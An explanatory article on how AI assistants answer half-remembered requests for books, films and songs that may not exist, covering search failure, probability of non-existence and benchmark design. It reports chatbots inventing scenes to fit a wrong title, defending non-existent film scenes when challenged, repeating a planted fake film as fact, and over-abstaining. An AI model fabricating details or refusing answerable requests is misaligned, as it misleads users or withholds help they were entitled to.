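# How AI assistants should answer when a half-remembered book, film or song may not exist

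## What a half-remembered request is and why a search for it can fail

People often forget the title of a book, film or song but can still retell a scene, hum a chorus or say where they were at the time. Many ask strangers on web forums to identify it. In *When the Music Stops*, Bhargav, Schuth and Hauff (2023) counted about half a million posts from 2017 to 2021 on one such forum, Reddit's r/TipOfMyTongue, almost a fifth of them about music. People also ask AI assistants, which are chatbots built on a large language model, often with a web search attached. An assistant can produce a title for almost any description. Sometimes that title is wrong, and sometimes no right title exists because nobody ever made the work the person remembers.

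A known-item search is a search for one particular item that the searcher has met before or believes to exist. *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) also gives a stricter definition, in which the item is "known to exist in the corpus", meaning the collection being searched. The paper studies tip-of-the-tongue requests, which are known-item searches by someone who has already seen, read or heard the item but "cannot recall a reliable identifier", such as its title, and can only describe it. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the yearly TREC contests for search systems, kept nearly the same wording in *Tip of the Tongue (TOT) 2025*.

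These definitions take it for granted that there is an item. So does the person asking. An assistant cannot safely do the same.

### The parts of a request

Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, in *Tip of the Tongue (TOT) Known-Item Retrieval Track*, show a request from someone looking for a film. Broken into its parts, it looks like this:

| Part | What the searcher wrote |
|---|---|
| Content of the item | Someone kidnaps a girl. Her "somewhat senile" grandfather writes to the heroes of adventure paperbacks, believing them real. One turns up to look for her, with a partner who will later write the book, and the girl's sister comes too. "Comedy ensues." |
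| Comparison | The heroes come from "books like" the Mack Bolan series |
| Hedges | "Think this was back in the 90s"; "I thought it was Bill Pullman" |
| Earlier failed search | Nothing like it appears among Pullman's credits |
| Context in which the searcher met it | None, beyond the guess at the decade |
| False memories (probable) | The decade and the star |

The last row requires some inference. In *Jake Speed*, a paperback hero and his author help a young woman save her sister from slavers, according to Rotten Tomatoes. That is very close to the request, but the film dates from 1986, and Wayne Crawford plays the hero. If this is the right film (the match rests on the plot alone), the searcher misremembered both the decade and the lead, and then looked through the wrong actor's films.

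A false memory, as used here, is a detail or a whole item that a person sincerely remembers but that is wrong. Nothing in a request shows which memories are false. Both errors here are hedged with "think" or "thought", but people also hedge correct details. When Arguello and colleagues removed the hedged sentences from the film requests in their 2021 study, a standard keyword search found fewer of the films.

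Other requests give a lot of context. One person looking for a sword-and-sorcery film recalls seeing it on network television during the day, between about 1986 and 1988, when they were three or four and had no cable. These viewing details don't describe the film, but a reader can infer from them that it existed by 1988 and that a broadcaster thought it suitable for daytime. The person also says that the film is not *Legend* but may resemble it, which rules out one candidate and provides a comparison.

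The 2021 study coded 1,000 film requests sentence by sentence. About 35% of sentences contained a hedge, 10% described context and 3% made a comparison. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same categories, including false memories, for requests about 53 kinds of thing, such as clouds and cheeses.

### How an assistant arrives at a title

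An assistant can answer from what its model learned in training or from a live search. Training on a very large body of text links descriptions to the titles that tend to go with them. Given a new description, the model generates a title that fits, piece by piece, without looking anything up. In a live search, the assistant turns the description into queries, sends them to a search engine or a catalogue, and picks a title from the results. With either method, a title that the assistant considers or offers is a candidate.

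*Overview of the TREC 2023 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*, by Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues, describes a contest in which most systems searched a collection of 231,618 Wikipedia pages. The organisers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for twenty film titles per request, starting with the likeliest. They then looked up GPT-4's titles in the collection and kept only exact matches, which would have removed any title it had made up without anyone counting it. An assistant talking to a person has no such filter unless somebody builds one.

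### Five causes of failure

A model may have learned about the item and still fail to produce its name. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state cannot say a word, but they can reject wrong ones and guess its first letter. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) looks for a comparable state in language models, which it calls "availability without accessibility", and examines whether some naming failures have a cause other than ignorance. In one of its cases, a model that had wrongly answered "isolationism" was given the option of reporting a tip-of-the-tongue state, and it answered "isolationism" again.

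With films, the sign would be a model that cannot name *Jake Speed* from its plot but describes the film accurately once given the title. Picking the title from a short list would be weaker evidence. *Knowing Without Naming* warns that a definition can point so clearly to one of four options that a model could choose it without having stored the word. *Before the Word* (2026) adds that models resemble people in the pattern of outcomes (failing to produce the name but succeeding at a related selection task), which does not imply a shared mechanism.

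The model may also never have learned the item. This is most obvious for works released after training, but an old book can also leave very little text to learn from. Lin, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Complex Queries for Tip-of-the-tongue Retrieval*, gathered 14,441 book requests with their answers from Goodreads, a site for readers. One parent wanted a picture book with a girl reading to her little brother on the cover and simple lines about a nose and eyes inside. The answer was *My First Book*, from 1984. The description on file gives the book's dimensions and mentions a guide for parents, but doesn't mention the girl, the boy or the nose. A model that met only that description in training could not match the parent's request to the book.

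A live search fails when the source lacks the item. Coverage, the share of existing items of a given kind that a catalogue, search index or model contains, can be poor even in a large collection. Bhargav and colleagues located the answers to 4,342 song requests on Spotify, but the songs for only 2,278 of those requests also appeared in the Wasabi corpus, an open research catalogue of two million songs. A search of Wasabi would have missed the songs for the other 2,064 requests, even though they were real recordings that anyone could stream. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the team matched songs by recording code, so a different recording of the same song would have counted as missing.

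Films did no better in the 2021 study. Of 762 answers with a link to the film database IMDb, 339 matched a Wikipedia plot description. Some of the others may again have failed to match because their Wikipedia pages lacked the IMDb link that the matching relied on. A search can also miss an item that is present if the search engine ranks it so low that the assistant never reads that far.

In other cases the item can be found, but errors in the description lead the search away from it. A Goodreads user remembered a New York novel involving a necklace of Marie Antoinette's, with a title "something like SOCIAL GRACES", read "probably in 2000". It was *Social Crimes*, first published in June 2002. One component of the system that Lin and colleagues built estimates the latest year in which the book could have come out, here 2000, and gives a score of zero to every book published later, including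 the right one. Other components score the title and the plot, so the system may still find it. A description can also merge two works, with the plot of one and the star of another, so that no single item fits all of it.

Finally, the item may never have existed. The New Statesman (2016) spoke to people who remember *Shazaam*, an early-1990s film in which the comedian Sinbad plays an incompetent genie who grants wishes to two children. No such film exists, but one man, whom the magazine calls Carl, recalls watching it with his sister and has enjoyed discussing it with her for twenty years.

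The 1996 film *Kazaam*, however, stars the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal as a genie, and Mic's *The bizarre story of the beloved '90s Sinbad "genie movie"* points out that its poster looks a good deal like the cover that believers describe. Someone who saw *Kazaam* and now pictures Sinbad in it is looking for a real film with a wrong description, so the case may belong with *Social Crimes* after all. But believers reject this explanation. Slate's *Sinbad Never Made a Genie Movie Called Shazaam* (2016) reports that Carl remembers avoiding *Kazaam* because it looked like a rip-off, and that a video-store employee remembers ordering two copies of Sinbad's film and one of O'Neal's.

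An absent item is one the assistant cannot reach, either because it is missing from the assistant's knowledge and sources or because it never existed. A song the model never learned is not absent if a search can find it. The person asking may be unable to help tell these cases apart. In CinemaBlend's *I’m Haunted By A Movie I May Have Watched As A Kid*, a writer who has spent dozens of hours over a decade searching for a story in which a horse-drawn carriage goes off a bridge no longer knows whether it was a film, a miniseries, a television show or a childhood fantasy.

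### Four statements that people confuse

An assistant that finds no match can report this in several ways, and it can easily move from a cautious claim to a bold one.

An assistant that says "I cannot name it" is claiming only that it has no candidate good enough to offer. It is not claiming anything about what a catalogue contains or whether the work exists, so the statement can be true under all five causes.

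Saying "It is not in this catalogue" is justified only if the search would have found the item had it been there. A keyword search with no hits rarely meets that standard, and supports only the weaker claim "I found no match in this catalogue". Even if an item really is missing from the catalogue, it may still exist. The songs sought in those 2,064 requests were all missing from Wasabi, but all of them existed.

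"It may not exist" conveys very little if taken literally, since the same is true of almost anything that nobody has found. But listeners will reasonably assume that the speaker has some reason for doubt, and they will notice that their own memory is now in question. An assistant that uses the phrase should therefore give that reason, for instance that the description closely matches a well-documented false memory.

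Saying "It does not exist" rules the item out everywhere, including in places nobody has searched. The fact-checking site Snopes says this about *Shazaam*, citing the absence of footage, stills, reviews, news articles and an IMDb entry, as well as Sinbad's statement that he never played the part. The missing records are evidence because a film with a well-known comedian in it should have left some. They would be much weaker evidence against a small-press picture book. Even a justified denial covers only the film as described, and Carl may have seen a different one.

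### Wrong titles, and no title

One forum user reported asking a chatbot for a surreal fantasy film in which there is a magic paintbrush and someone puts peanut butter on his head. The user meant *The Peanut Butter Solution*, a 1985 Canadian film, but the chatbot offered *The Pagemaster* (1994). It described the young hero entering an animated world, then added a magical paintbrush and a scene in which he accidentally gets peanut butter on his head. The user objected that *The Pagemaster* has no peanut butter scene. This single anecdote doesn't show how often chatbots do this, or whether the model knew *The Peanut Butter Solution* and failed to name it or had never learned it.

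The chatbot's answer, *The Pagemaster*, was an embellished match, which is a real title that the assistant describes with made-up details so that it fits the request. Those are the details a person would use to reject the film, so someone with a weaker memory than this user might have watched it. If the chatbot had described the film accurately, its answer would have been a wrong match, which is a real item, accurately described, that is not the one sought. The user would have noticed that the peanut butter was missing and moved on.

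A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun describes a related failure. When asked about a scene with a Hitler reference in *Good Will Hunting*, ChatGPT vividly described one, though the film has no such scene. The researcher's group then asked five leading models about non-existent scenes in films and novels, and found that models may defend such falsehoods when challenged. In these cases, the user named the film or novel and the false scene, and the model only had to go along with it. In the *Pagemaster* answer, the chatbot also chose the film.

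An invented title is one presented as real when no such work exists. A chatbot can still offer one when it searches the web. In *ChatGPT Browsing (Alpha) Model Spits Out Fake “Facts” I Published Online*, Boucher describes publishing an article about *Suckered*, a "lost" 1984 romantic comedy he had made up, starring the politician Ron DeSantis. About ten hours later, an early browsing version of ChatGPT, asked whether DeSantis had appeared in a 1980s film, repeated the story as fact and cited the article, though this was only one person's test. Checking a film database would probably have exposed *Suckered*, but not the error in the *Pagemaster* answer, because *The Pagemaster* is a real film that the database lists. Catching that error requires comparing the claimed scenes with an independent account of the film.

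An assistant can avoid all of these errors by abstention, which means declining to name an answer, for example by saying that it found no match. But it can also decline when it could have given the right answer, which is called over-abstention. The searcher who described the kidnapped girl had the plot almost entirely right. An assistant that declined because no Bill Pullman film of the 1990s fits would have withheld *Jake Speed* from someone who might have recognised it at once.

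## What a failed search says about whether the item exists

A failed search is evidence that an item never existed, but usually weak evidence, because searches miss many real books, films and songs. Its strength depends on how often the search would find a real work and how often people ask for works that never existed. Forum records give a rough idea of the first, but almost nobody has tried to measure the second.

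### How often a forum finds the answer

The largest count comes from *A Large-Scale Dataset for Known-Item Question Performance Prediction* (Fröbe, Schmidt and Hagen, 2023), which gathered 1.28 million questions posted on the Reddit forum r/tipofmytongue from 2009 to 2022 into a dataset called TOMT-KIS. It identified an answer for 47% of them. The share was 52% for films, 49% for books and 46% for music. Answers took about 12 hours on average, though one came in 53 seconds.

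These figures come from an automatic search of 1.28 million threads. In the threads that moderators had marked as solved, the team looked for a reply in which the asker wrote "solved", "thank", "yes" or "amazing", and counted the comment the asker was replying to as the answer. On a sample of 100 questions, 92% of the answers this rule picked out were correct (its precision), and it picked out 78% of the answers it should have (its recall). The rule misses more answers than it wrongly adds, so 47% is too low. Correcting for both errors gives about 55% (0.47 × 0.92 / 0.78), although a sample of 100 leaves that figure uncertain by several points.

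The yearly figures are another reason for caution. The rule found answers to at most 2% of questions in each year from 2009 to 2011, and to 48% in 2013. The forum's members surely didn't improve that much in two years, so the jump probably reflects a change in how the forum marked its threads. Those early years contain few questions and hardly affect the total. In *Unsupervised Memorability Modeling from Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval Queries*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2025) counted only about 24% of nearly two million posts as solved, using many Reddit forums from 2017 to 2022. The TOMT-KIS rate for the same years is around half. A solved rate depends heavily on which forums are included and what counts as proof of an answer.

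An unsolved question is also far from proof that the item doesn't exist. Perhaps nobody who knew the answer saw the post, or the asker got the answer and never came back to say so. Fröbe and colleagues quote an unsolved question about a video that recreates a surgery scene from *Grey's Anatomy*. A week later someone replied that they remembered the video too, but didn't think it had anything to do with *Grey's Anatomy*. The thread has no answer, but the reply suggests that the video exists and that the asker may have had a detail wrong.

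It would help to know in advance which requests are likely to fail. Fröbe and colleagues tested seven standard predictors, some based on how rare the words are, that estimate how hard a query will be from its words alone, before any search. They compared the predictions with how long the forum had taken to solve 100 test questions, if it solved them at all. The rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The test was small, and the word statistics came from news articles, so a better predictor may be possible. But even a good predictor of difficulty could not separate an obscure film from an imaginary one unless its makers had examples of both.

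### Wrong details in requests for real items

A person who gets the actor wrong may still be describing a real film, so errors in the description may be a weak clue that the item doesn't exist. According to Arguello and colleagues, Hagen and colleagues (2015) found false memories in 240 (9%) of 2,755 known-item questions from Yahoo! Answers. Many of these were mixed-up names, like the "Bill Pullman" in the request that seems to describe *Jake Speed*.

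However, Hagen's team kept only questions that they could match to a web page about the item, so all 240 people were looking for something real. The 9% is the share who misremembered a detail of a real item, and is not an estimate of how many people ask for items that don't exist. It may also underestimate how often people get details wrong in general, because badly garbled descriptions are harder to match to a page and so were less likely to be kept.

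A failed search is mainly a reason to search again. If a search with an actor's name finds nothing, for example, the assistant should drop the name or try other actors before drawing any conclusion about the film.

### Songs that turned up and a film that did not

In the mid-1980s, a German teenager taped a song off the radio, cutting out the presenter's voice and probably the title with it. His sister began asking about it online in 2007. It became known as "The Most Mysterious Song on the Internet", and searchers contacted the German music rights organisation and a presenter at the radio station, who didn't remember it. In November 2024, a Reddit user researching bands from a local music festival contacted a member of Fex, a group from Kiel. The song was their "Subways of Your Mind", which they had sold mainly on a cassette at their concerts in 1985.

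"Everyone Knows That" took less time. Someone posted a 17-second clip in October 2021, and some listeners suspected a hoax. In August 2023, a searcher found a song called "Ulterior Motives" in a Canadian rights database, registered to the brothers Christopher and Philip Booth. It was the right song, but this wasn't confirmed until April 2024, when two other searchers traced the clip to a pornographic film from 1986. The song had been in a searchable catalogue all along, but the searchers had no way to tell that the entry matched the clip.

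Both searches started from a recording, which is much better evidence than a memory. The search for "Ready 'n' Steady" is closer to the usual case because it started without one. The song appeared briefly on a *Billboard* list of songs just below the main chart, but collectors could not find a copy for decades, and some suspected the magazine had made it up to catch plagiarists. A copy surfaced in 2016.

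Many people have also searched for the supposed Sinbad film *Shazaam*. *The movie that doesn't exist and the Redditors who think it does* (Tait, 2016), a New Statesman article, describes hundreds of Reddit users comparing memories of it. One recalls a broken doll, the children wishing for a new wife for their father, and a final scene at a pool party. Another offered $1,000 for a copy. No copy has appeared, and Sinbad himself has said such a film should be easy to find.

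The number of people who remember an item can be a poor guide to whether it existed, as two of Tait's childhood memories show. She remembered chicken nuggets shaped like Bugs Bunny. Nobody she asked remembered them, but an old newspaper article proved that they had been on sale. She also remembered a pencil case that came free with school shoes. At least 500 people in her online poll remembered it too, but she could find no evidence of it.

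People can share a false memory because they have heard one another's accounts, as the psychologist Henry Roediger suggested to Tait. One *Shazaam* believer objected that she had written down her memory of the poster before reading anyone else's, and that hers matched theirs. But people can also make the same mistake independently. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) tested 100 adults on well-known images and found that some images produce the same specific error in many people. For example, many remember the Monopoly man with a monocle, which he has never worn. Transparent Replications' *Report #8* repeated the experiment and reproduced all ten of the findings it checked. According to the University of Chicago, where Bainbridge works, people are also confident in these errors. However, the experiment tested details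 of real images, and misremembering a whole film is a much larger error.

These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they can't show which outcome is more common. They do show that a real song can take thousands of people 17 years to find, and that hundreds of people can share a vivid memory of something that never existed.

### Calculating the chance

Let p be the chance, before the search, that the item never existed. Let s be the chance that the search finds the item if it does exist. The search can then fail in two ways. With probability p there is nothing to find. With probability (1 − p)(1 − s) the item exists but the search misses it. The chance that the item never existed, given that the search failed, is the first of these divided by their sum:

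p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are for items that never existed, so p = 0.05. A search that finds 90% of real items will find 855 of the other 950 and miss 95. The search therefore fails 145 times, and 50 of those failures (34%) are for items that never existed. The 5% is only an illustration, so the table also gives results for a lower and a higher value.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 |
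|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| p = 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

When s is high, small changes in it greatly affect the result. If p is 0.05, the item is still more likely real than not after a failed search that would find half of all real items, or even 90% of them. If the search would find 99%, the item is more likely not to exist. A search with no chance of finding the item leaves p unchanged.

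The same formula applies to forum searches. If people on r/tipofmytongue solve about 55% of requests, 45% fail. If 5% of all requests are for items that never existed, these make up 5 of every 45 failures, or 11%. So even after a large forum of enthusiasts has failed to find an item, it would probably be real. If 20% of requests were for nonexistent items, they would make up 44% of failures, which is still less than half.

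The formula rests on some assumptions that an assistant can easily break, including that a search for a non-existent item always fails. The assistant may offer a wrong match that the person accepts, or the search may turn up a fake. Snopes notes that the website College Humor posted "lost footage" of *Shazaam* as an April Fool's joke in 2017, and that a picture of Sinbad as a genie was really his face on a wrestler's body. If half of all searches for non-existent items end in a false success like these, a smaller share of failed searches will be for non-existent items. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.9, that share drops from 34% to 21%.

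Two searches that each find 90% of real items would together find 99% if their misses were unrelated. The chance that the item never existed would then rise from 34% after one failed search to 84% after two. But if both searches use the same wrong actor's name, they will tend to miss the same films. If the second finds only a tenth of the real items the first missed, the two together still miss 9% of real items, and the chance rises only to 37%. An assistant that rephrases one query ten times and finds nothing therefore has much weaker evidence than ten unrelated searches would give it.

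The same goes for searches that the person made before asking. Many people who post on Reddit say they have already tried a search engine. Those failed searches are a reason to start from a somewhat higher p, because the real items that are easy to find have dropped out. They are also a reason to expect less from another search of the same kind.

### How large p might be

No good estimate of p exists, partly because of how researchers build their collections. Arguello and colleagues kept only solved film questions, 2,072 of them, because they "could not confirm that all questions in fact referred to real movies". Bhattacharyya and colleagues also kept only solved posts. This makes sense for training or testing a search system, which requires known answers, but it excludes every request in which the item might not exist.

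TOMT-KIS keeps the unsolved questions, so it gives an upper limit on the share of requests that are for items that never existed. If about 55% of the forum's requests have a correct answer, that share is at most 45%. The real figure is probably far lower, because questions can go unanswered for many other reasons, but the dataset doesn't show how much lower. Someone could narrow the range by paying specialists to pursue a random sample of the unsolved questions. Every item they found would lower the limit, though there would still be some questions they could neither answer nor dismiss.

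Experiments on false memory produce much higher numbers, which should not be mistaken for p. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) showed 436 people short descriptions of film remakes, some with a clip. Some of the remakes were real and others were invented, such as *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. Depending on the film, between 40% and 73% of participants reported remembering an invented remake, with an average of 49%. Written descriptions were as effective as faked video at producing false memories.

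The study defined "memory" loosely, counting people who said they had heard of the film but never seen it. The highest figure, 73%, was for a *Captain Marvel* remake, and many of those people may have been thinking of the real *Captain Marvel*. Most importantly, the researchers had just told participants that these films existed, so the experiment measured how many people will claim to know a film after such a suggestion. An assistant needs to know what share of the people who come to it unprompted are describing something that was never made. That share could be tiny even if everyone is easy to mislead.

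Still, the study weakens the argument that someone who remembers a film must have seen one. Only 43% to 49% of participants remembered the real remake of *Total Recall*, about the same as for the invented *Matrix* and *Indiana Jones* remakes. When the researchers then warned them that some of the films might be fake, participants did much better, rating the real films 66 on average and the invented ones 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real).

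### Why doubt requires high coverage

If the prior chance that the item is imaginary, p, is 0.05, a failed search makes it as likely to be imaginary as real only if the search had about a 95% chance of finding a real item. Few searches are that good. The catalogue must contain the item, and the search must recognise it from a faulty description, so the chance of finding a real item, s, is the catalogue's coverage multiplied by the chance of recognising an item that is in it. If a catalogue contains 95% of films and the search recognises 80% of those, s is 0.76, and the chance that the film never existed is still only 18% after the search fails.

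A catalogue's coverage also limits how much even a perfect search can show. The Wasabi catalogue contained the songs for only 52% of the requests that Bhargav and colleagues had traced to Spotify. If p is 0.05, a failed search of a catalogue with that coverage could raise the chance of non-existence to no more than 10%. An assistant that said "this song may not exist" on that basis would be casting doubt on nine real songs for every imaginary one.

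A developer can estimate s by running the search on requests whose answers are known. The estimate will probably be too high, because those are the requests that somebody has solved. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that forum users show a weak tendency to identify popular items faster than obscure ones, and take longest over niche genres such as documentaries. The items that nobody has identified are probably even more obscure. If a search finds 90% of the test items but only 70% of the existing items users ask about, a failed search means a 15% chance that the item doesn't exist, but the developer will put it at 34%.

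A single value of s for all requests is therefore not much use. For a film like the supposed *Shazaam*, a search might have only one chance in a thousand of missing every record the film should have left. A failed search would then raise the probability that it never existed from 5% to 98%. For a song on a cassette that a band sold at its concerts, a web search might have had almost no chance of success, so its failure would be almost no evidence that the song never existed.

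The value of p also varies between requests. It is high before any search if the description matches *Shazaam*, but a description of a horse-drawn carriage going off a bridge doesn't match any known false memory. In that case, a failed search supports little more than "I found no match."

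## Testing assistants on items that can and cannot be found

Testing whether an assistant says "I found no match" at the right times requires some requests for which that is the right reply. The TREC contests and BLUR, two of the main benchmarks for tip-of-the-tongue requests, include only requests with a confirmed answer, so an assistant gets no credit in either for declining to answer.

### How TREC builds and scores its test

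The TREC tip-of-the-tongue track ran from 2023 to 2025. In their overview of the 2025 edition, Arguello and colleagues describe 622 test requests from three sources. People looking for a film had posted 172 of them on the forum I Remember This Movie. Two language models wrote another 300 from summaries of Wikipedia pages, with instructions to leave out the name and a suggestion to add "one or two plausible but incorrect details". Assessors at NIST wrote the remaining 150. The organisers showed them pictures of films, celebrities and landmarks, and asked for a description only when an assessor recognised the subject but could not recall its name. The assessor then saw the Wikipedia page and confirmed it was the right one.

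For each request, a competing system ranks up to 1,000 articles from a collection of 6,407,814 Wikipedia articles. The official measure is NDCG@1000, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first 1,000 results. Because each request has only one right article, the formula reduces to

1 / log₂(r + 1)

where r is that article's position in the ranking. A system scores 1 for putting the right article first, 0.63 for second place, 0.5 for third, 0.29 for tenth and 0.1 for thousandth. If the article isn't on the list, it scores 0. The final score is the average over all requests.

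The best run of 2025 scored 0.68. BM25, a standard baseline that ranks articles by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight, scored 0.17. According to NIST's *Runs*, the best system used several language models in sequence. One turned the request into a list of cues, others searched and re-ranked the articles, and for films GPT-5 set the final order of the top four.

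The system scored 0.68, but it put the right article first for between 35% and 63% of requests. The right article was somewhere on its list for 91% of requests, and the average of 1/r, where r is the article's position on the list, was 0.63. The share in first place would be 35% if all the other right articles were in second place, and close to 63% if they were all near the bottom. This is the relevant figure for an assistant that names a single title, and it could be about half the headline score.

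| Edition | Test requests | Articles | BM25 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 150 | 231,618 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 600 | 3,185,450 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 2025 | 622 | 6,407,814 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the requests changed. In 2024, a language model wrote 450 of the 600 requests. Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues report in *Overview of the TREC 2024 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* that systems typically did much better on these than on real posts about films.

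### Titles that match no article

One of the 2025 runs closely resembles a person asking a chatbot. Zhou, Mehta and Miyaguchi (2026), in *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to 20 Wikipedia titles per request. The list included the right article for 218 of the 622 requests (35%). BM25, which could list up to 1,000 articles, included it for 302 (49%). The Gemini run still scored higher, 0.30 against 0.17, because it usually put the right article first when it included it.

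Before submitting the run, Zhou and colleagues had to convert each title into an article number. They looked for an exact match, then for a redirect or alias (another name for the same article). If both failed, they removed any part in brackets, such as "(1994 film)", and tried again. Titles that still matched nothing could not go on the list. The team does not report how many titles it lost this way.

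Removing invented titles before scoring can hide many errors. If a model gives 19 invented titles and then the right one, the right one moves from twentieth place to first and earns a full point. A person reading the same answer in a chat would have to look up 19 non-existent films before reaching it.

The matching can even treat an invented work as a real one. If a model names a 1994 film that nobody made, but a novel with the same title exists, removing "(1994 film)" from the title leads to the article about the novel. The matching rule also affects the score. On the 2024 requests, Gemini's titles scored 0.59 when matched using redirects and 0.52 when matched using aliases, counting only the first ten places.

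An unmatched title may be invented, but it may also be a misspelled real title or a real work that has no article in the collection. Still, counting unmatched titles takes no extra work, and a tester could estimate how often the model makes titles up by checking a sample of them in a film or book database. The 2023 organisers could have done this with GPT-4's unmatched titles.

### BLUR and its human score

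BLUR, introduced by CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) in *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, tests whole assistants, including ones that browse the web. To build it, the team asked people to describe something whose name they had struggled to recall, and then to track it down. A second person, the validator, tried to identify the item from the description alone. If the two answers matched, the question went into the benchmark. If they didn't, the validator saw the right answer and the steps that led to it, and the team kept the question only if the validator then accepted the answer and could explain the mistake.

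The result was 573 questions about films, songs and books, but also places, sports and food. A quarter came with a file, such as a sketch or a recording. People answered 98% of the questions correctly. The best system, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 56% correctly, and the first page of a search engine's results contained the answer for 4%.

The 56% figure is out of date because it describes models from 2024. On BrowseComp, a related OpenAI benchmark that tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, the best score had reached about 92% by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

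The 98% is the share of questions that validators got right at the first attempt, but the same validators' agreement also decided which questions stayed in the dataset. If a validator got a question wrong and still disputed the answer afterwards, the question was removed and could not lower the human score. On r/tipofmytongue, where nobody removes the hard cases, people solve only about half of all requests. The 98% therefore shows that the questions have clear answers that a person with a browser can find, but not how well people do on half-remembered items in general.

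### How absent items drop out

Each of these teams needed an answer key, which is also why Arguello and colleagues had kept only solved questions in their 2021 film study. TREC took its real film posts from that dataset, and in all three years the organisers made sure the collection contained the right article for every request. With BLUR, the writer first had to find the item, so absent items would mostly have dropped out before a validator saw them.

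The required answer format also has no option for declining. The TREC (2025) guidelines call for a ranked list of 1,000 article numbers, and no number means "none of these". A team could submit an empty list, but it would score 0, the same as 1,000 wrong articles. Since there is no penalty for a wrong article, a team never gains by leaving one out. Several teams wrote code to fill any list that fell short of 1,000.

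BLUR's instructions tell the assistant to end with "Final Answer:" and a short string. Perplexity Pro searched once and, if the results didn't contain the item, stated that it could not answer. CH-Wang and colleagues list this among the failures, which is fair when every question has an answer. But Perplexity Pro and Microsoft Copilot both scored 27%, and the score doesn't show how many of their other replies were wrong titles and how many were honest refusals. Two assistants with the same score could therefore be very different for a user.

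In 2026 the contest moved to NTCIR, a series of search evaluations based in Japan. NTCIR (2026) has 500 test requests in each of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and still requires a ranked list of 1,000 articles. Its conference is due to be held in Tokyo from 8 to 10 December 2026. *SciToT* (2026) applies the idea to half-remembered scientific papers, but it generates its requests from existing papers, so every request has an answer. Broader tests of whether models decline to answer, such as AbstentionBench, HalluLens and PhantomBench, cover some of what these tests leave out, though they were not designed around half-remembered items.

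### Four ways to add absent items

One assistant may find an item that another cannot, so a tester has to make the item unfindable, or at least check that it is, for each system under test. There are four practical ways to do this, and they fail in different situations.

A tester can make an answerable request unanswerable by removing the answer from the collection. One 2025 TREC request describes a black-and-white comedy in which two people in a horse costume kick their pursuers and escape on a bicycle. The answer is *Another Fine Mess*. The tester can run this request once with the film's article in the collection and once without it. An assistant that can search only this collection should report no match when the article is missing. If it names a title just as confidently both times, it is not using its search results to decide whether to answer.

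TREC already has requests suited to this kind of test. When the organisers changed the collection for 2025, they warned that some requests from earlier years might be missing because the new collection lacked their articles. Of 900 earlier requests, 821 remain. The other 79 probably describe real items, with known answers, that are not in the new collection.

The main weakness of removing the article is that the model may still know the title from training. If it names *Another Fine Mess* from memory, it has helped the user, and a test that marks this as an error would encourage developers to aim for the wrong behaviour. To avoid this, the tester can first ask the model each question without search and use only the items it cannot name.

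Another problem is that deleting an item's article leaves related articles in place, and some of them may name the item. For example, the answer to one 2023 request is the 2005 film *War of the Worlds*. Deleting its article would leave those on the novel and the other adaptations. An assistant could also easily mistake one of these works for the answer, which makes the test harder but more realistic. Finally, somebody has identified every removed item, so these items are probably better known than the ones real catalogues lack.

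Testers can ask about films released after a model's training data ends, but the model may still know something about them. Trailers, reviews of early screenings and casting news appear months before a film does, and an adaptation shares its plot with an older book. A description that mentions seeing the film last month also reveals that it is recent. The test stops working as soon as a newer model comes out, and it is of little use for an assistant with web search, which can usually find a recent release.

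Someone describing a film a few weeks after its release hasn't had time to misremember its decade or its star. An assistant could therefore do well on these descriptions and still fail on a thirty-year-old memory.

A newer model may also know works released after the test collection was made. TREC's 2025 collection dates from November 2023, so it has no films from 2024. A tester who labelled a 2024 film "absent" because the collection lacks it would mark a correct answer as wrong.

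Writing descriptions of works that do not exist is the only method that produces requests for which any title is a wrong answer. A writer, or a language model with a prompt like TREC's, turns a made-up synopsis into a vague recollection. Combining the plot of one real film with the setting of another is closer to how people misremember.

It is hard to be sure that a work doesn't exist. With so many films and novels, a plausible plot may well match one by accident, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an obscure work doesn't exist. With blended plots, the assistant can also reasonably reply that the person is probably thinking of the first film and has the setting wrong. Testers should have someone check the titles that assistants offer and drop a request if one of them fits.

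Style is a subtler problem. If a language model describes every absent item and forum users describe every findable one, an assistant could score well just by telling the two kinds of prose apart. Results can differ widely between the two. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini's titles included the right article for 14% to 17% of requests in two sets of real film posts, but for 63% in the 2024 set, most of which a language model had written. On the 2025 test, though, their best system did about equally well on generated requests and real film posts. It is safer to have the same writers, with the same instructions, describe both the real works and the made-up ones.

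Famous false memories such as *Shazaam* make poor test items, because so many articles discuss them that a model can recognise them without any general ability to question whether a work exists. The test descriptions also have to stay off the web, or a browsing assistant may repeat them as fact, as happened with Boucher's *Suckered*.

A test set can also include long-unsolved posts, which are real requests with the oddities of real memory. TOMT-KIS contains hundreds of thousands of them, but they have no confirmed answer. Most are probably about real items that nobody recognised, so a tester who labelled them "absent" would penalise an assistant for solving one. They should be labelled "unknown" and left out of the scores for both naming and declining.

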